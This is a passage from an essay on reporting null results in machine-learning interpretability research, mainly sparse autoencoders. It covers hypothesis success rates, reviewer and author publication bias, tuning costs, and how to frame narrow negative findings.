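Kendiukhov's chart of outcomes covers only 111 of the 141 hypotheses, with 27 positive, 21 inconclusive and 63 negative. It omits the other 30 because they were variations in method that did not belong to one topic. The success rate is therefore 24% of the charted hypotheses or 19% of all 141. A negative verdict usually means that a result did not beat its controls, which is weaker than showing that the effect is too small to matter. Kendiukhov acknowledges that gaps in databases of known gene regulation may have caused some of the failures.

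The code, the report on each round and the raw results are public, so other researchers can check the verdicts. Producing such thorough records probably took much less work because an AI system wrote a report on every experiment as it went.

### What full reporting costs

Even after all this work, researchers may struggle to publish a null result. Karl and colleagues argue that reviewers use better performance as an easy substitute for harder judgements about a paper's value. They support this with argument and examples, but did not measure how reviewers behave. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* notes that it is hard to separate reviewers' choices from authors' reluctance to submit negative results. Evidence from other fields suggests that authors contribute more to the problem than reviewers, though they may be anticipating what editors want.

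Unpublished null results can make a method look better than it is, whoever is responsible for leaving them out. If 20 teams test a useless method at the 5% level, on average one will find an advantage. If only that team publishes, readers will see its result and not the other 19.

Tuning probably takes the most time. If each setting requires training a new SAE for 12 hours on one GPU, trying 150 settings takes 75 days. Few teams will spend that long on a method that seems not to work, and reviewers can always suggest that a little more tuning would have made it work. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results can also depend on lucky settings or carefully chosen datasets, so positive and null results need equally careful evaluation.

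One success, confirmed on new data, shows that a method can work, but a failure at one setting is little evidence about the others. A team with a small budget can still publish a useful null result if it fixes the budget in advance, gives the baseline the same amount, and limits its conclusion to the settings it tried.

Readers may also take one null result as evidence that a whole approach has failed. DeepMind's team reduced this risk by publishing its negative results alongside the uses for which it still expected SAEs to help. Prominent corrections also help. For example, Subhash and Josh added a notice to their early post on SAE probes when their results became more negative. The title and abstract matter most, because many people read nothing else. A narrow title such as "Probes on SAE latents do not improve anger detection in one chatbot" is unlikely to lead anyone to conclude that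 SAEs have failed.
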